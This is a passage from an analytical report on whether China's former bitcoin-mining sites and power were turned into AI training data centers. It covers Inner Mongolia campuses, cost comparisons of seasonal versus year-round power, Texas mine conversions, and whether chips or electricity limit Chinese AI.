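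The agencies planned the four remote hubs for work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis, not for AI training. The only AI work they mentioned was inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, which they listed among the jobs that need a fast connection to users. But training can also wait, since a delay of some milliseconds between a training cluster and Shanghai hardly matters. The program had therefore prepared suitable places for AI training before there was much demand for it.

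### Where the two maps overlap

The mining loads below are the estimates based on hashrate. China had only about 0.5 GW of mining load outside the four main mining provinces.

| Region | Mining load before the ban (GW) | Place in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 2.9 in spring, 0.5 at the height of summer | No hub |
| Sichuan | 0.8 in spring, 3.2 at the height of summer | Tianfu cluster, in and near Chengdu |
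| Inner Mongolia | 0.7 | Hub, with the Horinger cluster |
| Yunnan | 0.4 | No hub |
| Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia | Little | One hub each, with clusters at Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei |
| Chongqing and the eastern hubs | Little | Five clusters |

Planners put hubs in Gansu and Ningxia, which had hardly any crypto mining, but not in Xinjiang. Xinjiang would have been the obvious choice if they had wanted to reuse the miners' power, because it had the most mining for much of the year and its coal plants could run in any season.

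In Sichuan, the Tianfu cluster starts in two districts of Chengdu and the nearby city of Jianyang, according to Huld. The Heishui mine was about 300 kilometers from Chengdu, and many other mines were in similar mountain valleys. The provincial grid carries hydropower from the mountains to Chengdu, where data centers can use it along with every other customer on the grid. Dams whose only connection was a private line to a mine cannot supply the city.

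Inner Mongolia's largest AI campus is in Ulanqab, a city east of Horinger. Some maps, including the one in Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, treat the two as separate places. The 2021 plan allows Inner Mongolia only one cluster in principle and doesn't define its boundaries. The Inner Mongolia government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) defines the Horinger cluster as Horinger New Area and the Jining Big Data Industrial Park. Jining is Ulanqab's urban district, so the city is officially part of the program.

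It is less clear whether every campus in Ulanqab is inside the cluster. Many are in the city's Chahar High-Tech Development Zone, and the regional government named the Jining park without mapping it. This matters for subsidies because data centers with the equivalent of 3,000 or more standard racks are supposed to be built inside the cluster, and the region denies its support policies to those built elsewhere.

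### No mining in program data centers

Miners had often registered as data centers before the ban, so officials had reason to worry that they would move into the new ones. Gansu's provincial government (2022) ruled in *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* that "any data center is strictly forbidden to take part in virtual-currency 'mining' projects". Forkast's *Gansu Province warns no crypto mining within national data centers* describes this as a rule for the program's own server rooms, but the Chinese text covers every data center in the province.

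The sentence comes at the end of an item about monitoring. Gansu wanted a platform to track each data center's rack power, electricity and water use, and the share of its capacity being used. New data centers have to connect to it when they are built, and older ones in stages. The platform would make mining harder to hide than an electricity meter alone does, but it would depend on operators reporting honestly.

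Gansu's rule repeats the national ban on mining in data centers, which some underused data centers ignored. Neither the rule nor the ban stops a data center from using power that miners used to buy.

### The Inner Mongolia campuses

Huawei broke ground at Horinger on October 8, 2023. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) gives the area as 398 hectares and the planned capacity as more than a million servers, with new substations on the site. In August 2026 the campus had 170 MW of IT power, the electricity drawn by computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this supports about 81,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, and puts the cost at $6.4 billion. Epoch AI based its estimates on satellite images, company statements and the efficiency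 of Huawei's Ascend chips.

After its first AI building opened, the campus grew from 42 MW in June 2025 to 87 MW in May 2026, and the next building nearly doubled that by August. Epoch AI expects another building to bring it to 216 MW around the end of 2026, and a further one to bring it to 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

The campus in Ulanqab, owned by the data center company VNET, is larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of $8.4 billion. VNET has said the campus is designed for large language models and handles requests related to training. The chips may belong to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but Epoch AI labels that as speculation. If VNET completes nine buildings, the campus could reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100-equivalents in late 2027. That date could slip, because the western group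 of buildings is taking about twice as long as the eastern one did.

Xinhua reports that the first phase of VNET's campus opened in October 2024, but Epoch AI found that the first building only started operating around July 2025. They may be referring to different buildings. A VNET executive who scouted the location in 2022 told Xinhua that it was "still pretty desolate", and satellite images show workers clearing land in March 2024. Both opening dates are more than three years after Inner Mongolia's April 2021 deadline for closing its mines.

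Together the Huawei and VNET campuses have 391 MW of IT power, a little over half the 0.7 GW that miners used in the whole region. VNET's campus draws about as much as the Heishui mine could have drawn at its peak. Mining and AI training therefore need grid connections of similar size, but VNET's equipment and buildings cost billions of dollars.

Several other projects are at earlier stages. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, planned a 100 MW first phase at Horinger with four data center buildings and its own 110-kilovolt substation, according to China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024). In August 2026, the renewable energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab designed for up to a million accelerators and more than 2 GW. Envision has not disclosed how much power the campus uses now or which chips it will have, according to The Next Web's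 *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*.

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek is also building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips and eventually use power on a gigawatt scale. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

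Epoch AI expects a building with about 76,000 of these chips at Huawei's site to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW. At the same ratio, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would provide roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents and draw about 280 MW. That would be less computing capacity than VNET already has, and far less power than a gigawatt, so the full plan depends on later purchases.

| Campus | In operation | Planned or projected |
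|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW, 81,000 H100-equivalents, $6.4 billion | 351 MW, 141,000, $13.3 billion (early 2028) |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW, 123,000 H100-equivalents, $8.4 billion | 700 MW, 388,000, $26.5 billion (late 2027) |
| Volcano Engine, Horinger | No figure published | 100 MW in the first phase |
| Envision, Ulanqab | No figure published | More than 2 GW |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | Under construction | At least 160,000 chips, later about a gigawatt |

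Ulanqab had 172,000 petaflops of operating capacity in August 2026 and Horinger had 150,000, nearly all of it for AI, according to official totals reported by The Next Web. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. 廉 (2026) had put Hohhot, which includes Horinger, at just over 125,000 in June. All of Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops by August, almost four times as much as two years earlier. An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so if the official figures use that precision, the region has the equivalent of roughly 360,000 H100s. The Huawei and VNET campuses would account for more than half of that.

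The Chahar zone alone had 22 computing projects under construction in the autumn of 2026, with nearly 30,000 workers, according to Xinhua.

### Xinjiang outside the program

Xinjiang is building AI data centers although it has no East Data West Computing hub. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) reports that telecom and cloud companies have moved into Hami, a city in the east of the region, over about a year. Kashgar, near the border with Central Asia, is also building data centers. Green power in Xinjiang costs about a third of what coastal factories pay, and a computing company in Hami spends over 40% less on operations than one in eastern China.

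The Hami facility that Xinhua visited is small, with hundreds of servers in a 200-square-meter room that probably draw no more than a few megawatts. Its connection to Chongqing has a delay of about 50 milliseconds, which is too slow for uses such as autonomous driving but would not prevent model training. A lack of skilled staff might prevent it, since a local official said the equipment had arrived before the people who knew how to run it.

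Xinjiang also has an indirect link to the program. In *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, Chongqing's government (2026) wants to bring computing from Xinjiang into Chongqing's hub and supports companies that build a "Chongqing (Xinjiang)" computing base with clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators. At the power per accelerator of Huawei's newest chips, a cluster of 10,000 would draw about 18 MW, roughly as much as the average mine that Inner Mongolia closed in 2021. The power line from Hami to Chongqing carries more than 200 times as much.

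Xinjiang, where miners left the most year-round power, has much less documented AI computing than Inner Mongolia, where they left a quarter as much. Xinjiang's covert miners drew perhaps several hundred megawatts in 2025 and may well have used more electricity than its AI data centers.

### Has computing moved west?

Some analysts doubt that the program has moved much computing. In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene and Nick cite a 2025 ranking of provinces from a research institute under China's industry ministry. Hebei, next to Beijing, came first, followed by Guangdong and Jiangsu on the coast. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were fourth and fifth, and the rest of the top ten were Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Irene and Nick conclude that companies mostly build on the outskirts of rich eastern cities, as they do in other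 countries.

They also argue that planners overrated cheap electricity. The NDRC justified the program by saying that power can be 70% of a data center's operating costs. China Mobile paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in Hohhot in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses there. But operating costs leave out the buildings and the chips. Aqib Zakaria, also of ChinaTalk, estimates that electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW AI facility over three years.

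Epoch AI's cost figures point the same way. VNET's campus cost about $38 million per megawatt, so 400 MW would cost about $15.2 billion. At Inner Mongolia's price of 5.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity for the computing equipment would cost:

400,000 kW × 26,280 hours × $0.052 ≈ $0.55 billion

Electricity makes up about 3.5% of the AI project's total cost, so doubling its price would add less than 4% to that total. The same increase would force most bitcoin miners to shut down. Miners went to remote valleys because power was nearly their only running cost. An AI company has much less reason to follow them there, particularly if the site has poor connections or lacks engineers.

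Some western data centers have struggled to find customers. Those in Zhongwei, Ningxia's cluster, were two-thirds idle in 2021. *Oceans of data lift all boats*, by the German research institute MERICS, reports that the province still wanted to expand from 30,000 server racks in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025. MERICS thinks the program "defies market logic" because companies want their data near their customers. Irene and Nick cite a newspaper report about an AI center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city. Less than half of its racks were full, and the servers in them ran at less than 30% of capacity, so the center was doing less than 15% of the work it could have done.

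That center was probably small. Its operating costs were a little over 30 million yuan a year, about a tenth of what China Mobile paid in Hohhot for electricity alone. If 70% of that went to electricity at 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the center would have drawn about 7 MW. Several such centers could be half-empty without much effect on the national total.

Vacancy was common enough for the government to make rules about it. In 2022 Gansu told cities not to plan new clusters if their existing data centers were less than half full after a year in operation. The national government adopted a similar rule in *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), along with a national occupancy target of 60% by the end of 2025. Occupancy in Horinger New Area was higher, at about 76%, according to a report that Epoch AI uses in its estimates, but the servers in occupied racks were not necessarily busy.

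BloombergNEF, an energy research company, is more positive about the shift. By September 2026, more than half of China's planned data center capacity was in the north and northwest, according to its analysis in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*. BloombergNEF expects the area to become China's largest source of computing by 2028 and to have perhaps a third of operating capacity by 2030. Morgan Stanley predicted that remote regions would receive 2.4 GW of new data center orders in 2026 and 3.3 GW in 2027, about 70% of the total.

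These findings are compatible with the ranking that Irene and Nick use, because the ranking covers what companies had built by 2025 and BloombergNEF counts what they plan to build. The ranking also became outdated quickly, as VNET alone added about 100,000 H100-equivalents between July and December 2025. An addition that large is hard to reconcile with Irene and Nick's view that the west has a handful of data centers serving a sparse local population, given that Ulanqab has fewer than two million people.

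Some planned computing centers may not be built. In April 2026, the solar company Jinko Power announced a computing center in Zhongwei with 1 GW of IT power and about 50,000 racks, but it had signed only an agreement of intent, according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026). Judging by the cost of VNET's campus, the planned $3.6 billion would not come close to paying for the chips. BloombergNEF also sees a risk of overcapacity, and the central government now requires national approval for large projects before construction starts.

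Irene and Nick are right that the fastest growth isn't in the far west. Ulanqab is about 350 kilometers from Beijing, less than two hours by high-speed train, and network latency to the capital is under 5 milliseconds. It is close enough for Beijing companies to use it for inference as well as training, and to send engineers when something breaks. Hami and the Sichuan valleys have cheap power but lack these advantages.

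Gansu is an exception, and it also counts against the theory that AI followed the miners, because the province has almost no mining history. *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026) reports that the province's cluster at Qingyang passed 100,000 petaflops by the end of 2025 and that the province expected it to exceed 150,000 in 2026. A private data center executive told Stokols in 2024 that the company had a subsidiary in Qingyang, probably used for training AI models on Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. If that is true, this official hub was one of the likelier places for undisclosed training.

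### Prices, grid plans and energy quotas

After the ban, local governments continued to use cheap power to attract computing, offering it to data centers as they had once done for miners. In 2022 Gansu waived the fixed part of the electricity bill for big-data companies until the end of 2025 and promised to arrange cheap wind, solar and hydropower for those in Qingyang. In 2024 Inner Mongolia promised data centers a stable low price, provided that at least 80% of their power was green. However, these documents do not reserve the miners' former supply for data centers.

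The government also planned the program and the grid together. In May 2021 the four agencies encouraged data centers to buy electricity directly from power plants and to build dedicated lines to renewable plants. Four months later, regulators banned power companies from supplying crypto mines by dedicated line. In 2024 the national government called for planning large wind and solar bases jointly with the hubs, and Inner Mongolia told officials to reserve land for wind and solar farms and build grid connections ahead of demand.

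This planning was mostly for new supply. Huawei and Volcano Engine included new substations in their designs, and Ulanqab plans new wind and solar farms for its next data centers. The companies would have needed less new supply if they had planned to reuse the miners' old connections.

Energy quotas may be a less visible link between the old crypto mines and the program's data centers. Inner Mongolia closed its mines partly to meet its energy targets, and the agencies behind the program promised to help find energy quotas for projects inside the clusters. A province could therefore close its mines and give their energy allowance to data centers, even if the data centers used different power lines and buildings.

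That would be a real transfer from mining to computing, but no published document shows a province making it. Even if Inner Mongolia had passed on all the energy it expected to save, the savings would have covered less than three-quarters of the 9 TWh that Ulanqab's data centers were expected to use in 2026.

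## Whether a former mining site can run AI training

A former mining site can run AI training if it has a strong grid connection and year-round power, but its owner would have to replace almost everything else. One company in Texas spent about $13 million per megawatt of IT power, excluding chips, to turn a bitcoin mine into an AI data center, while a new mine costs less than $500,000 per megawatt. Many old sites in Sichuan and Yunnan have cheap power for only part of the year. That suited miners, but AI chips are much more expensive than mining machines and would sit idle for the rest of the year. Sites in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang mostly avoid that problem, but a developer there could just as easily get power for a new building.

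### What a mine leaves behind

| Item | What a mine leaves | What AI training needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and transformers | A substation, or in some valleys only a private line to a dam | A strong connection with room for cooling and reserves | Reuse or upgrade; a private line needs replacing |
| Backup power | Usually none | Batteries and generators | Build new |
| Cooling | Fans | Chillers or cooling towers, often with liquid piped to the chips | Build new |
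| Building and floor | A light shed with shelves | A clean, sealed hall for heavy racks | Gut or replace |
| Fiber links | A basic internet line | A fast outside line and a dense optical network inside | Build new |
| Staff | Electricians, technicians and guards | The same, plus network and cooling engineers | Keep some, recruit the rest |
| Supply through the year | Seasonal in the southwest, steady in the north | Constant power for months | Reuse in the north; add a second source in the southwest |

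The grid connection is the most valuable part of a former mining site, but it supports less AI computing than mining. Hut 8 (2025), an American mining company, reports that its new Vega mine in Texas uses only 1.06 times as much power as its mining machines, a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE). An AI data center needs more power for cooling and keeps some capacity in reserve. Galaxy, which owns a former mine called Helios in West Texas, gets 133 MW of power for IT equipment from a 200 MW connection.

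At that ratio, the average mine that Inner Mongolia closed, at 17 MW, would support about 11 MW of IT power, or about 5,400 H100-equivalents with the mix of chips Huawei uses at Horinger. Epoch AI estimates that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so most old mines are too small. But the Heishui mine in Sichuan, at up to 240 MW, could have supported about 76,000 H100-equivalents.

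Even a large crypto mine may need a larger grid connection. Core Scientific, which is converting a mine in Denton, Texas, planned to add 72 MW there. The Real Deal (2024) reported that upgrades to the transmission system would come between 2027 and 2029.

Training is also harder on a power supply than mining. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large training run can last for months, with each server drawing an average of 70% to 80% of its maximum power. The load is as steady from hour to hour as a mine's, but a server's demand can jump by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and all the servers in a cluster jump together. A provincial grid can absorb these swings, but they might destabilize a small dam on a private line unless the developer adds batteries to smooth them.

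Most mines have no backup power, because an outage costs the owner only the coins the machines would have earned. In a training cluster, an outage stops the whole run and loses any work done since the developer last saved the model. Galaxy therefore designed Helios with spare units in practically every system, according to Data Center Dynamics. Hut 8 argues that training can manage with less redundancy than services that customers use directly. This is plausible, but Hut 8 has a commercial interest in the claim because it hopes to sell Vega's design to AI customers.

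The fans in an old mine are of little use for cooling modern AI chips, which produce too much heat in too small a space. Caixin Global (2025) gives a PUE of 1.5 to 1.6 for air-cooled AI data centers and close to 1.2 for liquid-cooled ones, so cooling and other overheads take at least a third of an air-cooled center's power. Inner Mongolia's cold air makes any cooling system cheaper to run, but a new building nearby would get the same benefit. Some recent mines come closer to meeting AI's cooling requirements. Vega pipes liquid to its machines and can cool 180 kW per rack, compared with the 120 kW that Hut 8 cites for Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Most of the mines operating in China in 2021 predate such designs.

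Reusing a mining site's buildings saves less than one might expect. Galaxy began its conversion by demolishing part of the old data center shell. Core Scientific kept existing buildings at Denton, but fitting out the interior of one will cost $110 million, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*. That building adds about 20 MW, so the interior alone will cost about $5.5 million per megawatt. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the full cost of building a new data center in China at $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt.

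How strong the floor must be depends on the hardware. Mining machines are light enough to sit on shelves, while a full rack of AI servers can weigh more than a tonne. A concrete slab at ground level may hold it, but a raised or upper floor may not. Chinese hardware is somewhat easier to house because it draws less power per rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 600 kW across 16 racks, or 37 kW per rack on average, compared with 130 to 140 kW per rack at Helios, according to Data Center Map's *Helios Data Center*.

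A 100-megabit line can serve a 45 MW mine, but it would take two and a half years to deliver a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data. A 100-gigabit line would take less than a day. Helios has links of several terabits per second, partly because it may also be used to answer users' requests. A site used only for training could operate with much less bandwidth, and could receive its data on hard drives.

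Building the network between the chips is a bigger job, and a mine has no equipment for it. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 optical transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back, in each 384-chip system. At that ratio, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 180,000.

A converted site also needs more specialized staff. The Heishui mine employed 80 people, while Denton expected about 300 full-time jobs on site, according to Data Center Dynamics. Wages are a minor cost. ChinaTalk estimates that even 500 workers would cost a Chinese data center about $33 million over three years. Finding specialists may be harder, because 87.5% of China's data center specialists worked in the north, east and south of the country in 2021, according to a survey that Irene and Nick cite.

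### The cost of idle chips

Seasonal power is a much bigger problem for AI than for mining because AI equipment costs so much more. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus give a rough idea of the cost, assuming that the equipment lasts four years:

$6.4 billion ÷ 170 MW ≈ $38 million per MW

$38 million ÷ 4 years ≈ $9.4 million per MW per year

Running one megawatt of computing equipment all year at Inner Mongolia's price of 5.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour costs, before cooling:

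8,760 hours × 1,000 kW × $0.052 ≈ $0.46 million

A site that stands idle for half the year wastes $4.7 million per megawatt in equipment costs. Free electricity would save only about a tenth of that over a full year, and only $0.23 million over the six months the site runs.

Another way to compare the options is to work out the cost of a full year's computing from one megawatt:

cost = yearly equipment cost ÷ share of the year in use + price of a year's power

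The cost is about $9.9 million with year-round power at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. It rises to $18.8 million with free power for half the year, because the developer needs twice as many chips to do the same work. Year-round power would have to cost more than $1 per kilowatt-hour for the two options to cost the same.

The $38 million figure may be too high for China. Epoch AI's estimates for Texas are almost exactly the same per megawatt, so the figure probably comes from a standard multiplier rather than Chinese prices. ChinaTalk's estimate is less than half that, at about $18 million per megawatt of IT power. It assumes a 400 MW data center with $2.4 billion of construction and $4.2 billion of Huawei systems. This is probably too low, because it leaves out storage, ordinary processors and some networking.

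Estimates of Chinese power prices also vary. China Daily (2026) cites about 3 US cents for data centers, while ChinaTalk uses 6 cents for industrial customers. Fortune (2026) gives 5 cents in Ningxia and Gansu and 25 cents in Beijing and Shanghai. The 25-cent figure is far above the others but useful for testing an extreme case.

The table compares the cost of a year's computing from one megawatt under different assumptions. The last row is for mining.

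| Assumptions | Equipment and building per MW | Years in use | Year-round price per kWh | Cost with year-round power | Cost with free power half the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cost | $38 million | 4 | 5.2 cents | $9.9 million | $18.8 million |
| Same, lower power price | $38 million | 4 | 3 cents | $9.7 million | $18.8 million |
| Same, longer life | $38 million | 6 | 5.2 cents | $6.7 million | $12.5 million |
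| ChinaTalk's cost | $18 million | 4 | 6 cents | $5.1 million | $9.1 million |
| Most favorable to a seasonal site | $18 million | 6 | 25 cents | $5.2 million | $6.1 million |
| Bitcoin mine | $1.2 million | 4 | 5.2 cents | $0.76 million | $0.60 million |

Year-round power is cheaper for AI in every row, even at 25 cents. Cooling would add perhaps a fifth to the power costs, too little to change the result.

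Electricity makes up 4.6% of the total in the first row, close to ChinaTalk's 5%, but the match is partly luck. ChinaTalk assumes cheaper equipment, which raises electricity's share, but it also assumes that the equipment runs at 60% of capacity and is replaced after three years, which lowers the share.

### Why miners could follow the rains

For mining, free seasonal power is cheaper. Hut 8 built Vega for $430,000 to $450,000 per megawatt. Its machines run at 13 J/TH, so a megawatt powers about 77,000 TH/s. Machine prices follow Bitcoin's price, so the table uses $10 per TH/s, which adds about $0.77 million per megawatt. At that price, leaving the machines idle for half the year costs a miner $0.15 million, while a year's electricity costs $0.46 million. The advantage disappears if machines cost more than about $18 per TH/s. It is larger with old machines, which cost less and use more electricity.

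China's miners did better than this because they trucked their machines north for the dry season instead of leaving them idle. This required a second shed, which would add about $110,000 per megawatt a year over four years if it cost as much as Vega. Summer power that was 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than coal power would cover the cost of the shed, not counting trucking and lost time. Chinese sheds were simpler than Vega and probably cheaper.

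Even if the chips were easy to move, an AI developer couldn't save money by copying this. At ChinaTalk's figure of $6 million per megawatt, a second building would cost $0.3 million per megawatt a year over 20 years, which is more than six months of free electricity would save.

AI can use variable power if the developer installs only as many chips as the supply can support most of the time. Reddy, Palak and colleagues (2025) propose this for wind farms in *AI Greenferencing*. They size the computing to the output that a farm exceeds 80% of the time, which is about 5% of its peak capacity. They estimate that paying 2.5 cents for power instead of 8.5 cents makes up for the lost computing within five years. Their proposal is for inference, where software can send requests to another farm when the wind drops, but a training run is harder to move between sites.

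To run year-round on a small dam alone, a former mine could install only as much computing as the winter flow could power, so its cluster would be much smaller than its substation could handle. The site could instead buy grid power in the dry months, but only if it has a grid connection and the province has power to sell.

The same costs limit how much data centers can help use China's surplus wind and solar power. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, points out that the government's 2026–2030 energy plan treats computing as a source of demand for that surplus. Data centers can use the surplus, but they need another source of power when wind and solar output is low.

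### Two conversions in Texas

The Denton site shows that a conversion can be quick. Work began in November 2024, and the first 8 MW of AI computing was running by the end of May 2025. By July 2026 the site had 262 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to about 253,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates the site's cost at $9.9 billion, including chips.

At Helios, Epoch AI dates the first conversion work to May 2025. Galaxy delivered the building within about 13 months, and Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* estimated that the chips would be running at full capacity two months later. The first phase cost about $5.0 billion with chips. Its financing shows how much of that went on the site itself. A $1.4 billion loan covered 80% of the cost and Galaxy paid the other $350 million, according to Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised the company. The total of $1.75 billion is $13.2 million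 per megawatt of IT power, and about 27 times what Galaxy had paid for the whole mine in 2022. (The seller was short of money, so the mine was probably a bargain.)

The Helios conversion cost $8.75 million per megawatt of its 200 MW grid connection. ChinaTalk puts the cost of a new American data center at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt, so reusing the mine saved little or no construction money. For the next phase, Galaxy is constructing new buildings on open land at the same campus.

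A former mining site mainly saves American developers time. Newkirk and colleagues report waits of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions and four to seven years for new gas turbines. They compared several ways of powering a training center, counting the value of the computing lost while waiting. Off-grid solar with batteries, wired for direct current, was cheapest in 85% of US locations. This design costs 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than an alternating-current version, which implies that its power costs around 41 cents. At that price, a developer would pay about eight times Inner Mongolia's rate to start sooner.

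Such delays explain why so many American mining companies are switching to AI computing. According to Ansari (2026), analysts expected AI and similar computing to bring in about 70% of 2026 revenue at Core Scientific, IREN and TeraWulf, but only 13% at Riot, another large miner. So owning a mine doesn't guarantee a quick switch.

A Chinese developer has less reason to buy an old mine. The first AI building at Horinger was operating 20 months after Huawei broke ground, about as long as the whole Denton conversion took. Huawei's buildings there have averaged about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. If a new campus with its own substation takes no longer than that, an old mine's grid connection saves little time.

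Chinese miners have doubts about conversion too. *从中国矿场到全球棋盘* (算力之心, 2026) summarizes talks, mostly about mines abroad, at a 2026 industry summit in Hong Kong. An executive from Skyward Digital said that mines could not easily become AI data centers because the two differ so much. A speaker from Anovary, which has worked in the United States for several years, said that a high-grade AI data center could cost more than $10 million per megawatt, which fits the Helios figure. The speaker said that many mining companies can't afford one large cluster, and advised them to keep good power connections because an American mine might be worth far more as a data center.

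The founder of JDK Capital, an investment firm, warned miners that they were moving into AI late, because AI data centers opening in the second half of 2026 had been under way since at least mid-2024. Others at the summit were more optimistic. One liquid-cooling company got 70% of its revenue from mining in 2025 and wanted to get 70% from AI in 2027.

### Whether chips or power limit China

Many analysts think China is short of AI chips rather than electricity. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in every other ingredient of AI, including electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy. US export controls restrict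 China's access to it, and Chinese factories are only beginning to make it in volume.

A rough calculation supports the argument. At Horinger, each H100-equivalent takes about 2.1 kW of IT power, while Epoch AI's projections for Huawei's newer chips imply about 3.6 kW. At those rates, Huawei's entire 2026 output would draw roughly 1.8 to 3.2 GW, less than the 5.3 GW that China's bitcoin miners used before the ban. This estimate leaves out imported chips and those of other Chinese makers. But after the miners left, China added generating capacity equal to several times what they had used, so a lack of their power can't be what is limiting Chinese AI.

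Investment figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Ma cites an estimate that the largest American cloud companies spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as their four largest Chinese counterparts. McGuire attributes the gap to a lack of chips. Another possible reason, Ma suggests, is that Chinese companies rely partly on data centers the state helped pay for.

The usual reply is that abundant power makes up for weaker chips. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 by linking more than five times as many chips. It uses 4.1 times as much electricity, which would be a serious drawback in the United States but, they argue, matters much less in China. According to Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025), cheap power also frees Huawei from some of the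 engineering limits that Nvidia faces. Local governments have cut electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centers that use Chinese chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025).

ChinaTalk estimates that a Chinese data center with Huawei chips would need nearly twice as much power as an American one with Nvidia chips to do the same training work. Electricity for the additional 380 MW or so would cost about $0.35 billion over three years, while the additional buildings and chips would cost about $6 billion. The wasted power is therefore a small part of the extra cost of using weaker chips, and electricity subsidies make little difference to the total.

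Extra power can't produce more chips or fix their software. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, think that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips, but at a higher cost. Of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware.

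If chip supply improved, China could probably power the additional chips. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200 chips in a year. Those chips would draw about 4 GW, not counting cooling, based on ChinaTalk's figure of about 1.3 kW per chip, which includes each chip's share of the server and network. Fortune cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030.

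Scarce chips make seasonal sites even less attractive, because a developer whose chips sit idle can't easily buy more to catch up. But many Chinese owners already tolerate idle chips. Caixin Global put average use of the chips in Chinese AI data centers at below 30% in 2025. A local government that had already paid for equipment, or a developer who cared more about secrecy than cost, might accept a site that makes no commercial sense.

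## Documented conversions of Chinese mining sites

No known public source shows that a named mining site in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan or Yunnan has become an AI computing center. The nearest thing to a link is a state telecom company that appeared on a list of suspected mines in one city and runs data centers in another. The lack of reports makes a large, openly run conversion unlikely, but small or secret ones could have gone unreported. Some Chinese miners did turn mines abroad into AI data centers.

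### What would count as proof

Proving a conversion requires evidence that the AI center stands on the same plot as the mine or uses the same substation. It also requires a dated source showing mining there and a later one showing accelerators running there, not just planned.

A company's name doesn't reliably show whether it mines cryptocurrency. CoinDesk reported in 2020 that officials had inspected more than 30 big data and cloud computing companies in Inner Mongolia and found that 21 were cryptocurrency mines.

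For American conversions, the owner's statements alone often come close to meeting this standard. Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center* describes a former factory that Hyperscale Data bought in 2022. The company ended mining there in September 2026 and has a 20 MW lease for AI computing. Bloomberg's *Bitfarms to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining to Focus on AI Data Centers* (2025) reported only a plan by Bitfarms, a Canadian miner, to convert a site in Washington state. Such companies advertise their conversions because investors may value them more highly as AI businesses, whereas a Chinese owner who did so would be publicizing its past in a banned industry.

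Three weaker links are worth recording, but none of them proves a conversion:

- **Same industrial park.** This means something in a park of a few city blocks and almost nothing in a very large one.
- **Same company.** A company can close a mine in one province and build a data center in another without reusing anything.
- **Same power plant.** If both customers buy through the public grid, they may have nothing else in common. A private line from a small dam would be much stronger evidence, because it can reach only a few buildings.

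### Xinjiang

Zhundong, a coal district where crypto mining had to stop on June 9, 2021, is the best-known former mining area in Xinjiang. No published report describes an AI center at any of its former crypto-mining sites. Xinhua has described AI data centers in Xinjiang, but they are in Hami and Kashgar, outside Zhundong's prefecture, Changji.

Even a new AI center inside Zhundong would be weak evidence that a mining site had been converted. The park is about half the size of Belgium, so the center could be an hour's drive from the nearest former mine.

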